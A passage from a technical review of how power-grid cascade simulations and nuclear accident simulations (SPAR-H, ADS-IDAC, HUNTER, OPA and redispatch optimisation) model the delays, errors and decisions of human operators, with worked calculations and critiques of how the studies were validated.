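Besides using delays to model when an operator acts, a simulation can use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely the operator is to fail. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling of Electric Grids Operators* (Li and Le Blanc, 2020) reviews this method for use in cascade simulations, along with task analysis and cognitive architectures, which are computer models of human thinking. Human reliability analysis is attractive for large simulations because it can represent an operator with a few multiplications.

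SPAR-H, a method that the NRC uses for nuclear plants, starts with a human error probability of 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for a simple action, such as pressing a button. Diagnosis here covers all mental work, including the decision to act. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out. The analyst then multiplies each base rate by performance-shaping factors, which represent the conditions of the task. Wang and colleagues list these values:

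| Factor | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10, nominal 1, extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme 5, high 2, nominal 1 |
| Complexity | High 5, moderate 2, nominal 1, obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10, nominal 1, high 0.5 |
| Procedures | Missing 50, incomplete 20, poor 5, nominal 1, diagnostic 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading 50, poor 10, nominal 1, good 0.5 |
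| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5, nominal 1 |
| Work processes | Poor 2, nominal 1, good 0.8 |

An unfit operator, like inadequate time, makes failure certain. For a diagnosis with barely adequate time and extreme stress, the error probability is

P = 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

High complexity would multiply this by another 5 and give 2.5, which can't be a probability. Where three or more factors apply, Wang and colleagues therefore use

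P = P₀M / (P₀M + 1)

where P₀ is the base rate and M the product of the multipliers. The result is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. Two factors can cause the same problem, however. Barely adequate time and missing procedures give 0.01 × 10 × 50 = 5, so a program needs a limit there as well.

SPAR-H sorts available time into discrete levels. Whaley and colleagues define time as barely adequate when the time available equals the time required, and as nominal when there is a small margin. A difference of one minute can therefore change the error probability tenfold, which is why they warn analysts against overly precise estimates. The 0.1 multiplier for extra diagnosis time also requires more than 30 minutes, so it could never apply to an operator with a 15-minute window, however simple the problem.

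### A cascade that makes its operators worse

Wang and colleagues (their paper appeared in November 2018) put SPAR-H inside a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state has three parts: the number of failed lines, F; the operators' response level, H; and a marker that shows whether the cascade has stopped. At each step the cascade stops with probability

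P_stop(F) × g(H)

and otherwise one more line fails. P_stop comes from power-flow simulations in which operators always respond correctly. The function g reduces it to allow for human error:

g(H) = 1 − bP

where P is the human error probability and b sets how much an error matters at that stage.

The test system is the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard model grid with 186 lines. The response level rises with the number of failed lines and the capacity of the largest one. The model considers only time and stress, and with the 1% base rate for diagnosis its settings give these values:

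| Level | Failed lines | Largest failed line | Error probability | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | and up to 80 MW | 0.1% | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6–10 | or 80–500 MW | 2% | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 11–50 | or 500 MW and above | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | More than 50 | Any | 100% | 0 | 1 |

More failures therefore raise the error probability, which makes a further failure more likely. The loss of one 500 MW line is enough to raise the error probability from 0.1% to 50%. (The paper's table assigns high stress to level 2 but its text says nominal, which would halve the error probability there to 1%.)

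Wang and colleagues start each cascade with two failed lines. In one test, demand is 75% of generating capacity, lines can disconnect at 70% of their own capacity, and 30% of demand is exempt from load shedding. Without human error, the probability of a blackout falls exponentially with its size. With human error, the distribution has a power-law tail, so very large blackouts are more likely. When demand is 90% of generating capacity, the power-law tail appears even without human error. If lines disconnect only at 90% of their own capacity and 1% of demand is exempt from load shedding, the tail is exponential at every demand level tested, even with human error.

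The paper shows these results as curves, but they can be calculated directly from its equations. In the 75% case, the chance of stopping (P_stop) is about 6% at each step once roughly nine lines have failed. With perfect operators, about 8% of the cascades that reach 11 failures go on past 50. At level 3, human error cuts the chance of stopping to 1.5% per step, and 55% of those cascades go past 50. With the higher disconnection threshold and almost no limits on load shedding, the share that goes past 50 with human error returns to about 8%. In this model, better automatic and planned defences can compensate for very unreliable operators.

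The effect of human operators depends heavily on the base rate. If the modeller treats the operator's task as a simple action, with a base rate of 0.1%, only 10% of those cascades go past 50 failures, barely more than with perfect operators. The paper lists base rates for both action and diagnosis but doesn't specify which one its curves use. The diagnosis rate seems more likely, because the action rate would hardly change the results.

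At level 4, Wang and colleagues set b to zero because operators can no longer influence the outcome. But P_stop is based on the assumption that operators respond correctly, so after the 51st failure the model uses the same stopping probability as it would for perfect operators.

Shuvro, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, add the operators' training and experience. They make the error probability depend on three performance-shaping factors that vary continuously instead of taking a few fixed levels. They connect these factors to the grid by histogram equalisation, which matches two distributions by rank, so the most severe human conditions go with the states that have the most failed lines. The distribution of human conditions comes from experimental estimates, but the matching assumes that more failures always mean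 more error. The extended model gives the probability of a blackout over time after the initial event and identifies combinations of conditions that are both common and dangerous.

SPAR-H's training multipliers suggest that, at level 3, high experience would reduce the error probability from 50% to 20%, and the share of cascades that go past 50 failures from 55% to about 18%. Low experience would raise the error probability to 83%, but this makes g negative, so a modeller who added a training multiplier to the 2018 model would also have to change b.

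### Delay, error or wrong diagnosis

An alarm flood could make an operator slower, more likely to fail or more likely to do the wrong thing. Many studies model only one of these effects. *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (2016), for example, simulates only operators' response time in local distribution grids. It finds that average response time affects measures of how long power interruptions last, and suggests also modelling the quality of operators' decisions.

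A small invented example shows why the choice matters. An overloaded line disconnects after 15 minutes unless the operator relieves it. If the operator still hasn't acted after 30 minutes, the fast phase begins and the grid blacks out. The normal operator is the one from the earlier examples (lognormal, median 10 minutes, σ = 0.6). The other three versions represent the same alarm flood, each adjusted to give a 25% chance of a blackout:

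| Operator | No line lost, no blackout | Line lost, no blackout | Blackout | Blackout if the fast phase starts at 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 22% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Median delay doubled to 20 minutes | 32% | 43% | 25% | 9% |
| 22% chance of never acting effectively | 58% | 17% | 25% | 23% |
| 22% chance of a wrong action that starts the fast phase | 58% | 17% | 25% | 23% |

The slow operator loses the line far more often than the other two, although all three have the same chance of a blackout. Another 15 minutes prevents nearly two-thirds of the slow operator's blackouts but very few of the others'. A planner who chose the wrong version could spend money on extra time when the operators needed clearer information.

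The last two rows have the same percentages but different timing. The operator who never acts causes a blackout at 30 minutes, whereas the one who takes a wrong action usually causes it before minute 15, while the overloaded line is still in service. A faster wrong decision therefore makes matters worse. A model that treats every error as a failure to act can't produce these early blackouts.

If a modeller represents the flood with both the doubled delay and the 22% chance of ineffective action, the chance of a blackout rises to 42%. Using both may be correct if the flood slows operators and separately causes errors, but it counts one effect twice if the modeller derived both adjustments from the same late responses.

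Whaley and colleagues give the same warning about SPAR-H. If a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should choose either time or complexity as the main cause, unless each independently makes failure more likely. In *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) study how far correlations between the factors affect their multipliers.

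The 2018 Markov model may contain this kind of double counting. At level 3, Wang and colleagues multiply the error probability by 10 for barely adequate time and by 5 for extreme stress, and they attribute the stress to the short time. Without the stress multiplier, the error probability falls from 50% to 10%, and the share of cascades that go past 50 failures falls from 55% to about 12%. The threat of a major blackout could still justify some stress multiplier, even without time pressure. With the multiplier of 2 for high stress, the share is about 18%.

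## How do nuclear accident simulations model a crew that thinks?

The grid models described so far use a formula to set how slow or error-prone the operator is, without modelling the operator's reasoning. Nuclear researchers have built simulated crews that read instruments, form a belief about the accident and act on it while a model of the reactor runs in parallel. This work is part of dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, which simulates how many versions of an accident develop over time as equipment and people affect each other.

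Several of these studies use the same accident, a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core runs through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water outside them. If a tube breaks, reactor water, which may be radioactive, leaks into that separate supply. The crew has to identify and isolate the leaking steam generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure and stop the emergency pumps that inject water.

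### Why a fixed event tree struggles with timing

A conventional risk study represents the accident as an event tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the injection pumps started or whether the crew equalised the pressure on the two sides of the tubes. Analysts assign a probability to each answer in advance. The tree represents the order of events but not their timing, so a crew that isolates the leak after 11 minutes follows the same branch as one that takes 19. But the slower crew starts its next task with a plant that has leaked for eight minutes longer.

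Experiments with real crews show that such differences matter. *Software Implementation and Demonstration of the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) summarises experiments in which fourteen licensed crews handled tube ruptures in a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In one version of the accident, four crews unintentionally triggered an automatic system that closes the steam lines. Three of them then needed extra time to cool the reactor, and came close to the time limit or passed it. An analyst using a fixed tree would have to foresee that interaction and add a branch for it, or include its effect only as part of an average.

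A discrete dynamic event tree grows its branches while the simulation runs. When something uncertain happens, the program copies the current state of the plant and crew and continues each possible outcome separately. UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview* lists four kinds of trigger: equipment failures, a physical quantity crossing a threshold, operators' decisions or actions, and random variation in timing. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its branches:

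P(sequence) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Each probability p is conditional on what has already happened in that sequence. If a crew has a 50% chance of working fast, a valve then has a 99% chance of opening, and the crew then has a 90% chance of reading the result correctly, the sequence in which all three happen has a probability of about 45%.

*Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis* (Acosta and Siu, 1993) applied an early version of the method to a tube rupture. It described the crew by its diagnosis, planned actions and quality, all of which could change at random. The plant's pressures and temperatures followed fixed physical rules and affected the probability of each branch.

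In a dynamic tree, the plant model calculates the time available for an action, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. The model finds when the action stops helping in each branch, and an earlier mistake by the crew can shorten that time.

### One cycle of ADS-IDAC

The best-developed simulated crew is probably ADS-IDAC, short for Accident Dynamics Simulator with Information, Decision and Action in a Crew context. Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018), in *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification in the ADS-IDAC Dynamic PSA Software*, trace its development back more than 25 years. Each cycle runs roughly as follows:

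1. A plant model, RELAP5, calculates the reactor's pressures, temperatures and flows for the next short interval.
2. A control panel module turns these values into instrument readings. A separate hardware module can make an instrument fail, so the panel may be wrong or incomplete.
3. Simulated crew members scan the panel and filter what they find. Their attention is limited, so they may miss a reading.
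4. They form an assessment of the situation from what they noticed, including a diagnosis of the accident.
5. They choose a goal and a strategy for reaching it, and resolve conflicts if several goals compete.
6. They operate the controls. The plant model calculates the effect, and the cycle starts again.

In ADS-IDAC, a scheduler keeps the crew and the plant on the same clock and creates the branches. The simulated crew acts on what it believes the plant's state to be, x̂(t), rather than on the true state, x(t), so the simulation can produce a crew that confidently takes the wrong action.

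In *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, Coyne (2009) added the engine that makes the simulated crew's decisions. To diagnose an accident, the simulated operator compares the symptoms with a matrix linking symptoms to possible events. The simulation's branches can then represent a crew that works through a procedure quickly or slowly, skips a step, relies on memory instead of checking the panel, acts on a belief about the plant, or sets a control differently.

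Some of an operator's characteristics stay fixed throughout a run, including limits on memory, the threshold at which a belief becomes active, and preferences among goals and ways of solving problems. A knowledge base represents the operator's training and experience. According to UCLA, it holds what the operator needs to assess the plant, follow procedures and recall memorised responses. Two crews with identical instruments can therefore act differently because one prefers to follow the procedure and the other trusts its memory.

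In ADS-IDAC, Coyne represents the pressures of an accident with three factors that change during the run: the load from time constraints, the load from incoming information, and how critical the plant's condition is. The chance of skipping a step depends on these and on the fixed factors. Stress thus has causes inside the simulation, whereas the Markov model of the 118-bus grid raised it according to the number and size of failed lines.

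Crew members also check each other's work. Azarkhil (2013), in *Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems*, extended the model to include supervision, communication, and the detection and correction of colleagues' errors. She ran the extended model on a simplified steam plant and compared cases with average and bad supervisors. In such a model, a misreading may do no harm if a colleague catches it, but a poor supervisor can let it through. A model with one operator and one error probability can't distinguish these cases.

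### A tube rupture with a hidden leak

The Halden crews faced two versions of the tube rupture. In the base version, radiation alarms on the steam side pointed to the leak almost immediately. In the complex version, a steam line broke at nearly the same time as the tube. The reactor shut down automatically and valves closed off the steam lines. The remaining radiation instruments on the steam side failed without the crew's knowledge, so the plant looked as if it had only a broken steam line.

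| | Base version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find and isolate the leaking generator | 970 s | 1,614 s |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 623–1,312 s | 1,289–1,928 s |
| Time limit | 1,200 s | 1,500 s |
| Average time to cool the reactor | 512 s | 400 s |
| Average time to lower the pressure | 441 s | 350 s |

Most crews met the limit in the base version, but half missed it in the complex one. Crews did the later tasks faster in the complex version, partly because the accident had already determined which cooling method to use.

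The crews' times varied less than the earlier formulas would suggest. The log standard deviation σ, estimated roughly from the fastest and slowest times, was about 0.22 for the base version and 0.12 for the complex one, both below the NRC's default of 0.28. These crews practised tube ruptures regularly and shared the same procedures, so times in other control rooms may vary more.

Diaconeasa and Mosleh simulated the complex version in ADS-IDAC. The crew starts with the general emergency procedure, which checks the safety systems and helps to diagnose the accident. With working radiation instruments, the crew would normally move to the tube-rupture procedure at step 19. Without them, it can reason its way to the diagnosis or continue to step 21, where the water level in the steam generator reveals the leak. In the simulated sequence that Diaconeasa and Mosleh chose, the crew continued to step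 21, as one of the 14 real crews did.

They multiplied the probabilities of the crew's decisions and actions along that sequence, from the start of emergency injection until the crew had isolated the generator. The crew had a 12.18% probability of failure, and a Monte Carlo calculation with 100,000 samples gave a range of 10.45% to 17.31%.

Diaconeasa and Mosleh report good agreement with the Halden results, but this is hard to reconcile with half the crews missing the time limit. If every crew had a 12.18% chance of failing, seven or more of the 14 would fail in about one in 1,600 such experiments. At 17.31%, that would happen in about one in 200. The simulation and the experiment may count failures differently, because a simulated crew that isolates the generator late could still count as a success. If so, the agreement is about whether crews eventually find the leak, and does not show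 whether ADS-IDAC predicts how long they take.

The range of 10.45% to 17.31% is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Its width comes from a variance that Diaconeasa and Mosleh assumed, based on other human reliability methods' estimates for the Halden tasks. The range doesn't account for the possibility that the rules for noticing, diagnosing or choosing are wrong.

### HUNTER, a simpler virtual operator

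HUNTER (Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability), developed by Idaho National Laboratory, uses much less psychology. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues explain in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* that it relies on existing plant procedures to keep the modelling simple. A task module works through the written steps, an individual module adjusts the operator's performance, and an environment module supplies plant data. Each procedure step can test a plant value, and the result determines whether the virtual operator continues, carries out substeps or moves to another procedure.

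An analyst divides every step into small standard actions, called task-level primitives, and HUNTER draws a random time for each. The time distributions come from experiments with real operators in the laboratory's control room simulator, while the base error probabilities are assumptions based on THERP, the older method mentioned earlier. The medians below follow from the published distributions.

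| Action in the control room | Median time | Middle 90% of times | Base error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an indicator | 8 s | 2–30 s | 0.1% |
| Obtain information | 8 s | 3–22 s | 0.1% |
| Operate a control | 9 s | 1–65 s | 0.1% |
| Select or set a value | 19 s | 3–116 s | 0.1% |
| Give an instruction | 12 s | 3–41 s | 0.3% |
| Receive an instruction | 7 s | 1–32 s | 0.1% |
| Decide with a procedure | 35 s | 3–153 s | 0.1% |

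An operator takes about 80 seconds on average to check one indicator, make one decision and operate one control. The decision takes about 50 of those seconds, so faster controls would save little time. The operator would fail at this step about 0.3% of the time if the errors were independent and any one of them ruined the step. But Boring and colleagues say there is still no definitive way to combine such changing error probabilities into one figure for a whole task, so their demonstration predicted times instead.

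HUNTER's performance-shaping factors can change as the accident develops. Its design lets stress build up with a lag and linger after its cause has gone, raises fatigue with hours on duty, and recalculates how much time the operator has. For complexity, the developers adapted SPAR-H so that plant conditions set the multiplier without an analyst's judgement:

C = 1.65 + 1.27(L + D + B) − 0.00025T − 0.00507W

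L, D and B equal 1 if the plant has lost its outside power supply, diesel generator or battery, respectively, and 0 otherwise. T is a temperature and W is the reactor's power. Losing all three supplies adds about 3.8, on a scale where SPAR-H's highest complexity multiplier is 5.

The equation suits a station blackout, in which a plant loses its power supplies, but it would be a poor guide to the complex tube rupture. That accident was hard because the radiation instruments failed, which involves none of the three losses and would hardly change C. Even when a formula calculates complexity automatically, someone still has to choose the right plant conditions for each type of accident.

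### HUNTER's tube-rupture results

Boring and colleagues simulated the tube rupture 1,000 times under each set of conditions, ending each run when the crew identified the leaking generator. The Halden times also included isolating the generator, so the researchers subtracted the time crews had spent on that, about 10 minutes in the base version and 12 in the complex one.

| | Base version | Complex version |
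|---|---|---|
| Halden crews, average | 370 s | 894 s |
| HUNTER, complexity multiplier 1.664 | 391 s | 655 s |
| HUNTER, complexity multiplier 2.416 | 391 s | 951 s |

The multipliers apply only to the complex version. The base result is encouraging because the timing data came from a different set of experiments. HUNTER was 21 seconds (5.7%) too slow, although the paper's discussion puts the gap at 16 seconds. Neither figure is precise to the second, since the Halden average depends on subtracting a rounded "about 10 minutes".

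The complex result is much weaker evidence. Boring and colleagues calculated the multiplier of 2.416 from the two Halden averages, dividing 894 by 370. Multiplying HUNTER's base time by 2.416 gives about 945 seconds, so once the base times agreed, the complex times were almost certain to agree too. The multiplier of 1.664, which came from the whole task, including isolation, left HUNTER 27% too fast.

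Even a multiplier that fits the total time can misrepresent why crews took longer. In the complex version, real crews took additional diagnostic steps, while the virtual operator took the same steps more slowly. A designer who used HUNTER to test a new radiation display would see no benefit unless someone changed the multiplier by hand. The same multiplier would also lengthen the cooling and pressure tasks, which real crews completed faster in the complex version.

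The comparison with Halden has two other limits. The virtual operator used recorded plant data, so its delays could not alter the accident. The comparison also covers only average times, so it doesn't test whether HUNTER produces enough slow crews.

*HUNTER Procedure Performance Predictor* describes a better test. Researchers would calibrate the model on one accident, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, then use it to predict the tube rupture and compare the prediction with how crews performed.

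### Links to EMRALD and Rancor

HUNTER's developers planned to connect it to other programs that could simulate the accident. One was EMRALD, a discrete-event simulator also from Idaho National Laboratory, which analysts have used to study plant security and emergency work with portable equipment. EMRALD had no built-in model of human reliability. Together, EMRALD would manage the tasks and the plant, and HUNTER would supply the probabilities, durations and decisions of the people involved.

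Rancor is a simplified nuclear plant simulator with fewer controls and simpler physics. Students can learn to operate it, so researchers can run large experiments even when licensed operators are scarce. It can also run faster than real time, so a virtual operator can repeat an accident many times. In *Rancor-HUNTER*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues present the simulator and virtual operator together as both a source of data and a way to model operators, and say that more data is needed. Student data can show how a new display changes the order of actions or the number of errors, but students may lack the habits that licensed crews develop through training.

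### What the extra detail costs

Simulating the crew can show why a failure happened in enough detail to suggest a fix. In the complex tube rupture, the ADS-IDAC sequence shows that an instrument failed and that the procedure didn't reach the water-level check, which gave the useful clue, until two steps later. A plant could move that check earlier and run the simulation again.

The drawback is that a modeller has to set values for memory limits, belief thresholds, preferences, working speeds and the chance of skipping each step, and crews can't report most of these directly. Many combinations of values may fit the same observed times. A crew that takes five minutes too long could have worked slowly, missed a reading or followed a wrong diagnosis, and 14 crews in one accident provide little evidence for choosing among these explanations.

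Calibration can also make a model look more predictive than it is. Coyne used Halden data to calibrate ADS-IDAC, then predicted how crews would handle a loss of feedwater and compared the predictions with experiments. He then modified the plant and operator models and made a final comparison with the same experiments. The first comparison is the fairer test of prediction, because the final one shows that the model can reproduce the crews' behaviour once its author knows what they did.

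Ten branching points with two outcomes each produce 1,024 sequences, and twenty produce more than a million. Coyne concludes that a relatively small number of branching rules can capture much of the variation between crews, which keeps the tree manageable. A modeller could also discard unlikely sequences, but with twenty even splits, every sequence has a probability just below one in a million, so a cut-off of one in a million would discard the entire tree. The program therefore has to keep a running total of the probability it discards.

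Using only a few branches for response time introduces another error. The operator in the earlier examples has a median response of 10 minutes and σ = 0.6. If two equally likely branches at 5.5 and 18 minutes replace the full distribution, the chance of missing a 15-minute deadline rises from 25% to 50%, while the chance of missing a 30-minute deadline falls from 3% to zero. Adding more branches reduces the error but enlarges the tree.

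HUNTER avoids much of this growth by sampling complete runs and following written procedures, but it works best where crews do what the procedure tells them. ADS-IDAC can represent an operator who departs from the procedure because of a mistaken belief, and who may make the accident worse as a result. For a familiar accident with a good procedure, HUNTER is probably the better choice because it is simpler. The extra psychology in ADS-IDAC could be worth including for the complex tube rupture, although the published comparison doesn't yet establish that.

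### Adapting the simulated crew to a grid

A grid version would first need a different physical model that calculates how lines heat up and how voltage and frequency change. Its control panel module would have to reproduce late measurements and alarm floods. To simulate the Ohio control room of August 2003, the panel would have to show no alarms for most of the slow phase.

A crew model for power grids would also have to include operators in more than one control room. A realistic model of the Italian blackout, for example, needs two crews with different displays, different beliefs and a telephone link between them. Azarkhil's work on communication is a starting point, but it covers one team that follows formal procedures and runs a single plant. Neighbouring grid companies may disagree about what is happening or who should act.

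Grid operators often have several possible remedies and no procedure for choosing the best one. HUNTER gives decisions made with no procedure an error probability of 1%, ten times that of decisions made with one, but its published timing data doesn't include how long decisions without a procedure take. That time could be the largest part of a grid operator's response time.

A grid also has more ways to fail. The 118-bus test network has 186 lines, which allow about 6.3 million ordered sequences of three line failures. Giving operators two possible responses after each failure raises the total to about 51 million. Most of these sequences are extremely unlikely, so a program could concentrate on overloaded lines and stop creating operator branches once the fast phase begins.

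New timing data would have to come from grid operators in training simulators, or at first from volunteers using a simplified grid simulator modelled on Rancor. A second publication titled *Rancor-HUNTER* describes the nuclear version as a useful surrogate for human performance in other complex systems. Times for checking an indicator or operating a control may carry over to the grid. How long operators take to diagnose a problem or negotiate with another control centre depends much more on the system and the people, so a grid model would need its own measurements of these times.

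## How do power-grid cascade simulators represent operator actions?

Most grid simulators calculate the best correction for the current state of the grid, as if a perfect operator had chosen it, and don't model how the operator decides. They then make this operator less perfect in different ways, for example by adding a delay, a chance of inaction or a limit on how fast power plants can respond.

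### Redispatch as an optimisation

To relieve an overloaded line, a simulator needs a rule for which power plants to adjust, by how much, and when to disconnect customers. The usual rule is a linear program, a calculation that minimises a weighted sum within fixed limits. Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger (2012), in *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach*, give a complete version. Apart from some weights for distance, it minimises

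Σ|ΔP_j| + W ΣΔD_i

where ΔP_j is the change in output of plant j, ΔD_i the demand disconnected at location i, and W a penalty on load shedding. The solution has to meet four conditions:

- Supply must still match demand, so ΣΔP_j = −ΣΔD_i. If customers drawing 50 MW lose their supply, the plants must produce 50 MW less in total.
- Each plant's output stays between zero and its maximum.
- No location loses more demand than it has.
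- The flow on each line stays within its limit: |F_ℓ + Σ_a s_ℓa ΔI_a| ≤ kF_ℓ^max.

In the last condition, F_ℓ is the present flow on line ℓ, F_ℓ^max is its rating, and ΔI_a is the change in net power entering the grid at point a. The sensitivity s_ℓa is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt entering at a. The sensitivities stay constant because the model uses DC power flow, an approximation in which the flow on a line depends only on the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The approximation makes the calculation fast but can't represent a voltage collapse.

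Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 120 MW. Moving 1 MW of production from plant A to plant B reduces the flow on the line by 0.5 MW. Disconnecting 1 MW of customers at the far end, while plant A produces 1 MW less, reduces it by 0.8 MW. The operator can remove the overload by shifting 40 MW between the plants or by disconnecting 25 MW of customers. Shifting counts as 80, because both plants change by 40 MW. Disconnecting counts as 25 + 25W, for the change at plant A plus the weighted loss of customers. If W were 1, disconnecting would have the lower total and would be chosen even though plant B had spare capacity. With any W above 2.2, shifting has the lower total. If plant B could add only 10 MW, the solution would use all of it and disconnect 18.75 MW of customers to remove the rest of the overload.

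*Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* sets W, the penalty for disconnecting customers relative to changing a plant's output, at 100, while Schläpfer and colleagues use 10,000. The difference is smaller than it looks, because they also multiply the penalty for each change by 1, 10 or 100 depending on its distance from the overloaded line. With W at 100, their penalty for disconnecting customers next to the line would be no higher than for changing a distant plant's output, whereas at 10,000 it is a hundred times higher.

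A high penalty on load shedding helps keep customers supplied in the calculation, but it can favour a slow remedy. If plant B could raise its output by only 2 MW a minute, the 40 MW shift would take 20 minutes. After 15 minutes, the calculated time limit for the overload on the Swiss line in 2003, the line would still be 5 MW over its rating. Load shedding takes effect much sooner, but the linear program doesn't model time, so it can't compare a small loss of supply now with a larger one later.

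The results also depend on the factor k in the line condition. In Schläpfer and colleagues' model, the operator receives an alarm when a line reaches 100% of its rating and reduces the flow to 80%, so that the overload doesn't return straight away. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* uses one value as both the trigger and the target. When its operator always redispatched, a value of 100% gave the lowest average loss of supply. The loss was about 30 times higher at 90%, because the operator disconnected customers to prevent overloads that had not yet happened, and about 20 times higher at the highest tolerance tested. These ratios come from one 100-node grid, with line failure rates that the researchers had not checked against real ones.

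*Identification and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Power Grids with Protective Actions* (Zhai, Xiao and Zhang, 2019) instead defines the best correction as the one that minimises the sum of the squared changes. Squaring spreads the adjustment over many locations, and the formula has no separate penalty for load shedding. In the example above, this method would disconnect about 22 MW of customers, even though redispatch alone could clear the overload. A modeller could prevent this by fixing the demand at each location, but the simulator then couldn't shed load when shedding was necessary.

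### The optimum applied at once

OPA, an influential family of cascade models, represents operator actions with a linear program that has no delay. After lines fail, the program calculates new plant outputs and any load shedding. Overloaded lines then fail with a set probability, and the cycle repeats. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* describes these cascades as essentially instantaneous.

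A simulation that applies the optimum at once assumes that the operator acts instantly and knows every flow in the grid, that all the control centres act as one, and that the plants reach their new outputs before anything else fails. In the Italian blackout, such an operator would have reduced Italy's imports at 03:01, without a telephone call, and by enough to relieve the overloaded line.

OPA assumes that operators respond instantly. This is less of a problem for its original purpose, which was to study the statistics of blackouts over long periods without reproducing each one in detail. It is a serious problem when someone uses the model to judge operators' tools, because the model can't show how much time a faster alarm display would save.

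Zhai and colleagues also apply their correction in full, but only once, at a cascade step that the modeller chooses. Plant outputs and demand stay fixed for the remaining steps. The operator can therefore act late, but the delay is measured in cascade steps rather than minutes, and the operator cannot make another correction if another line fails. They wanted to find the most damaging initial disturbance, and a single correction keeps that search manageable.

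### No operator for the first hour

*Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Subramanyam, Roth and colleagues, 2020) leaves operators out of the cascade. Its kinetic Monte Carlo simulator gives each line a failure rate that depends on the current state of the grid, and uses these rates to determine which line fails next and when. It then recalculates the flows and rates. A run ends when the grid collapses or after one hour, a limit based on the typical time scale of operator actions.

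An hour is a long time to wait for an operator. In 2003, the Swiss operators telephoned Rome after ten minutes. The delay matters less in this study because Subramanyam and colleagues were examining what operators can do before the first failure. They looked for power-plant outputs that make a cascade unlikely, then simulated 1,000 cascades from each set of outputs on the 118-bus test network, starting each with two failed lines.

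When plant outputs were set without regard to the risk of failure, an average of 0.88 further lines failed and customers lost an average of 106 MW, out of a total demand of about 4,200 MW. With the strictest limit on failure rates, the averages fell to 0.33 lines and 60 MW, while generation cost only 0.01% more. A different simulator, with more kinds of automatic protection, showed smaller reductions of just over 25% in failed lines and 10% in lost demand.

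Neither simulation included operators, who might have prevented some of the later failures even without safer plant outputs. The benefit of those outputs could therefore be smaller on a real grid, particularly in cascades that take most of the hour to develop.

### An operator who may choose badly

*Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* gives the operator three possible responses to an overloaded line. The operator disconnects the line with probability p₁, does nothing with probability p₂, or redispatches and sheds load with probability p₃. Inaction represents an operator who has misjudged the state of the line, which then continues to heat up and fails after

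t = (1/ν) ln[(T_e − T₀) / (T_e − T_c)]

where T₀ is its temperature when the overload begins, T_e the temperature it would eventually reach, T_c the temperature at which it fails, and ν the rate at which it adjusts to a new temperature. Take a line that was carrying half its rated power, with 1/ν equal to 15 minutes. It fails about 15 minutes after a 20% overload begins, or 7 minutes after a 50% overload begins. If something else changes the flows first, the simulator calculates a new time.

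Disconnecting the line protects it from damage. In the experiments, a damaged line takes at least three hours to repair, and eight on average, while an undamaged one can return much sooner. But the disconnected line's power moves to other lines and may overload them. The operator can also cause problems by reconnecting a line too early, and some lines in the paper overheat again shortly after they return to service.

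The worked example is a grid that supplies about 2,000 MW and loses four major lines. Its operator responds in one of three ways:

| Response | Demand lost | Duration | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 MW | 21.3 hours | About 20,700 MWh |
| Load shedding only | 108 MW | 25 hours | 2,700 MWh |
| Redispatch and load shedding | 73 MW | 25 hours | About 1,800 MWh |

In this example, shedding load without redispatching prevents most of the loss, even though it is not the best response.

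The operator in the example acts immediately or never, so the results don't show what happens when an operator acts late. Schläpfer and colleagues make the same criticism of the model. The example does show how the time available to act can shrink. The first overloaded lines took 3.6 hours to fail, far longer than the Swiss line could have lasted. The next failures followed after 12 minutes, then another 24, then about 2. An operator with a fixed half-hour delay would have had ample time to act before the first failures but almost none by the end.

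### A 60-second race in extreme heat

*Resilience Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures* (Khazeiynasab and Qi, 2020) models redispatch as one of several events with different delays. Redispatch takes 60 seconds, automatic load shedding acts after 3 seconds of low voltage, and a relay that trips a line without an overload takes 0.2 seconds. At each step, the simulator calculates when every possible event would occur, carries out the earliest one and recalculates the state of the grid.

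Not every overloaded line fails. The probability is 30% for an overload of 1% and rises to certainty at 50%. If a line is going to fail, it does so after 20 seconds at 50% above its limit, and smaller overloads take proportionally longer. For a line with no earlier overload, this gives

t = 10/x seconds

where x is the overload as a fraction of the limit. A 10% overload lasts 100 seconds and a 25% overload lasts 40, so redispatch arrives in time only if the overload is below about 17%. Khazeiynasab and Qi note that one line in the 2003 North American blackout took 31 minutes to fail after sagging into a tree, while some relays act on an overload within seconds. Their formula covers both processes, but its times are much closer to those of relays.

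The simulator chooses the redispatch using a simple rule instead of a linear program. It starts with the most heavily overloaded line and changes the output of the plants that affect that line most. If a line is 10 MW over its limit and the plant sensitivity is 0.4, generation must change by about 26 MW, including a 5% margin. Relieving one line may overload another, so the simulator repeats the process until no visible overloads remain or it reaches a set number of rounds.

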